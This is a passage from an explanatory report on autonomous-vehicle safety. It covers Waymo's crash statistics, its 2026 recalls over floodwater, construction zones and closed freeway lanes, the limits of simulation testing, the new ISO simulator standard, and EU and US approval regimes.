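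Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have over the same distance on surface streets. Its figures imply 3 such crashes where about 58 would be expected. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. An earlier peer-reviewed version by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

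The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, but the same correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. In Phoenix, this correction explains the whole difference between the two benchmarks. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. This weighting is reasonable but has a large effect. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark and about 64 per cent below the corrected figure from Teoh and colleagues.

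Even the less favourable figure is a large improvement. The two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where the cars have driven. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo combines them with serious injuries, and 271 million miles is only about the distance needed, by RAND's calculation, if nobody dies. Other companies do not publish the mileage needed for such a comparison. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a system safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

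### The recalls of 2026

Waymo also had to recall all or most of its driverless fleet several times in 2026, through filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,791 | Car slowed for floodwater on a faster road but did not stop | Restrictions on when and where cars drive, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
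| 17 June | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones and drove through at speed | New software; freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, while Waymo develops a remedy |
| November | 4,488 | Cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the filing |

The first recall followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going.

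The construction-zone recall followed thirteen events described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six of them, in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

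The problem soon returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. A Waymo car also drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

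An earlier Waymo fix may also have failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it.

These recalls are consistent with the crash statistics, which leave out human driving on freeways and count only collisions, so a car that speeds past road workers without hitting anyone does not appear in them. But the recalls do reveal a weakness of such statistics, whose usual confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently. Seven cars made a similar mistake on the same day, presumably because they ran the same software and met the same cones. If crashes came in groups of seven, the statistical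 error would be about 2.6 times as large.

### Simulation and the recalls

The recall filings do not mention simulation. Waymo may never have simulated these situations, or may have simulated them unrealistically. The Critic may also have accepted behaviour that it should have rejected. Each explanation would need a different remedy.

The flood is the clearest case. Waymo had published its simulated flood two months before, so being able to generate such scenes was not enough to prevent the failure. More realistic pictures of water would probably not have helped, since the real car detected the water. Exposing the mistake would have required either a simulation of what deep water does to a car at that speed or a rule in the Critic against driving into deep water.

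DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, distinguishes perception failures in construction zones, such as missing a closure sign, from planning failures, such as getting the order of priorities wrong. Engineers need realistic sensor data to find the perception failures, but they could find the planning failures in a much simpler simulator that gives the software a correct list of the objects around the car.

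The November incidents are the strongest evidence against relying on simulation to confirm a repair. Waymo says it tests improvements in the Simulator before release, yet its cars entered closed lanes again a few months after the June update. Still, the new incidents may have had other causes, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they had become rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove. DoNews recommends rebuilding each real failure in many versions, with different speeds, cone positions and traffic. It also cites research by Shuo Feng and colleagues on a "seesaw effect", in which training that makes a car safer in some situations makes it less safe in others. Engineers therefore have to retest the situations the car already handled well.

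Simulation may still be useful despite this evidence. Waymo's recall filings would not include failures that the company found and fixed in simulation, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of failures simulation catches.

### How to judge a simulator

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for deciding whether a simulator for automated vehicles is trustworthy. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the standard covers the simulator's performance, how its developers built it, and how engineers use it. How engineers use it matters because a simulator can suit one purpose but not another. For example, a simulator without realistic camera images might be fine for testing priorities but not for testing whether a car recognises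 cones. The self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes it will be extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

The most direct test of a simulator's performance is a paired run, in which engineers stage a situation on a track, recreate it in the simulator, run the same software in both, and compare the results. The self-driving company Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7 per cent from its own version of this test. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that the score reflects how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. She argues that companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Waabi deserves credit for publishing a figure when its competitors have not.

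But one overall score is a poor basis for a safety claim, because it can hide large errors in a few dangerous situations. For example, if a simulated car stops 2 metres short of an obstacle, engineers need to know whether the real car could travel 2 metres further, and they can't learn that from an average over whole drives. A better measure is the difference between the real and simulated stopping positions. With 199 paired emergency stops, engineers can use conformal prediction to take the 190th smallest difference as a band with 95 per cent coverage. If that difference is 0.6 metres, the real car should stop at least 1.4 metres short of the obstacle, provided conditions are similar to those in the paired stops.

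The harder problem is that learned simulators are most valuable for events too rare or dangerous to reproduce, such as tornadoes, and no paired runs exist for these events. Engineers can still test parts of the simulation by measuring how lidar pulses reflect from standing water, driving a test car through a shallow flooded lane, or placing cones on a closed track in the pattern that fooled the seven cars. If the simulator predicts these results correctly, its predictions for similar but more dangerous scenes become more credible. These predictions are still extrapolations, and there may be little relevant data to support them for scenes with elephants.

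### What authorities accept

Before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle in the European Union, it needs type approval, an official decision that the vehicle's design meets the rules. Regulation 2022/1426 was the first European framework for approving automated driving systems. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how regulators deal with software whose behaviour they cannot fully inspect. They limit approval to stated conditions (the operational design domain) and test how the whole vehicle behaves in a set of scenarios. They also rely more on road tests and on monitoring after the vehicle enters the market. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about the software and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

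This criticism is fair, but every method of assessment leaves some uncertainty, and monitoring at least gives regulators a chance to find what earlier tests missed. Two newer United Nations rules, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that their test environments are credible. The new ISO standard can support that evidence but does not replace the rules' requirements.

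In April 2026, the Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, the system requires a human driver to pay constant attention, so its safety depends on the driver as well as the software. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW refuses to explain how it evaluated the system or why it considers it safe. RDW says that publishing these details would reveal trade secrets, and Tesla had pressed it for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters also found that Tesla had given European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW says it did not rely on those figures and carried out extensive tests of its own on closed tracks and public roads.

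The secrecy matters beyond the Netherlands because RDW has promoted approval across the EU. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objects to basing EU-wide approval on a single national decision. Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping its software secret, but RDW could publish the distance driven, the test conditions, the number of failures and the criteria for passing without revealing how the software works. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether its tests support its conclusion.

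In the United States, manufacturers don't need federal approval before they put automated driving systems on the road. Waymo decides for itself whether a new version is ready, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo says it uses crash statistics to check that process afterwards, not to define what is safe enough. NHTSA can investigate and oversee recalls once problems appear, and states can restrict driverless cars, as California did.

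NHTSA now plans to set requirements for how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether a vehicle complies. Fixed tests would provide that certainty, but companies could train their software to pass them. A test with one arrangement of cones would show little about how a vehicle handles other arrangements, so NHTSA would do better to vary the details and keep some versions secret. The agency intends to ask for public comments first and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published draft tests.
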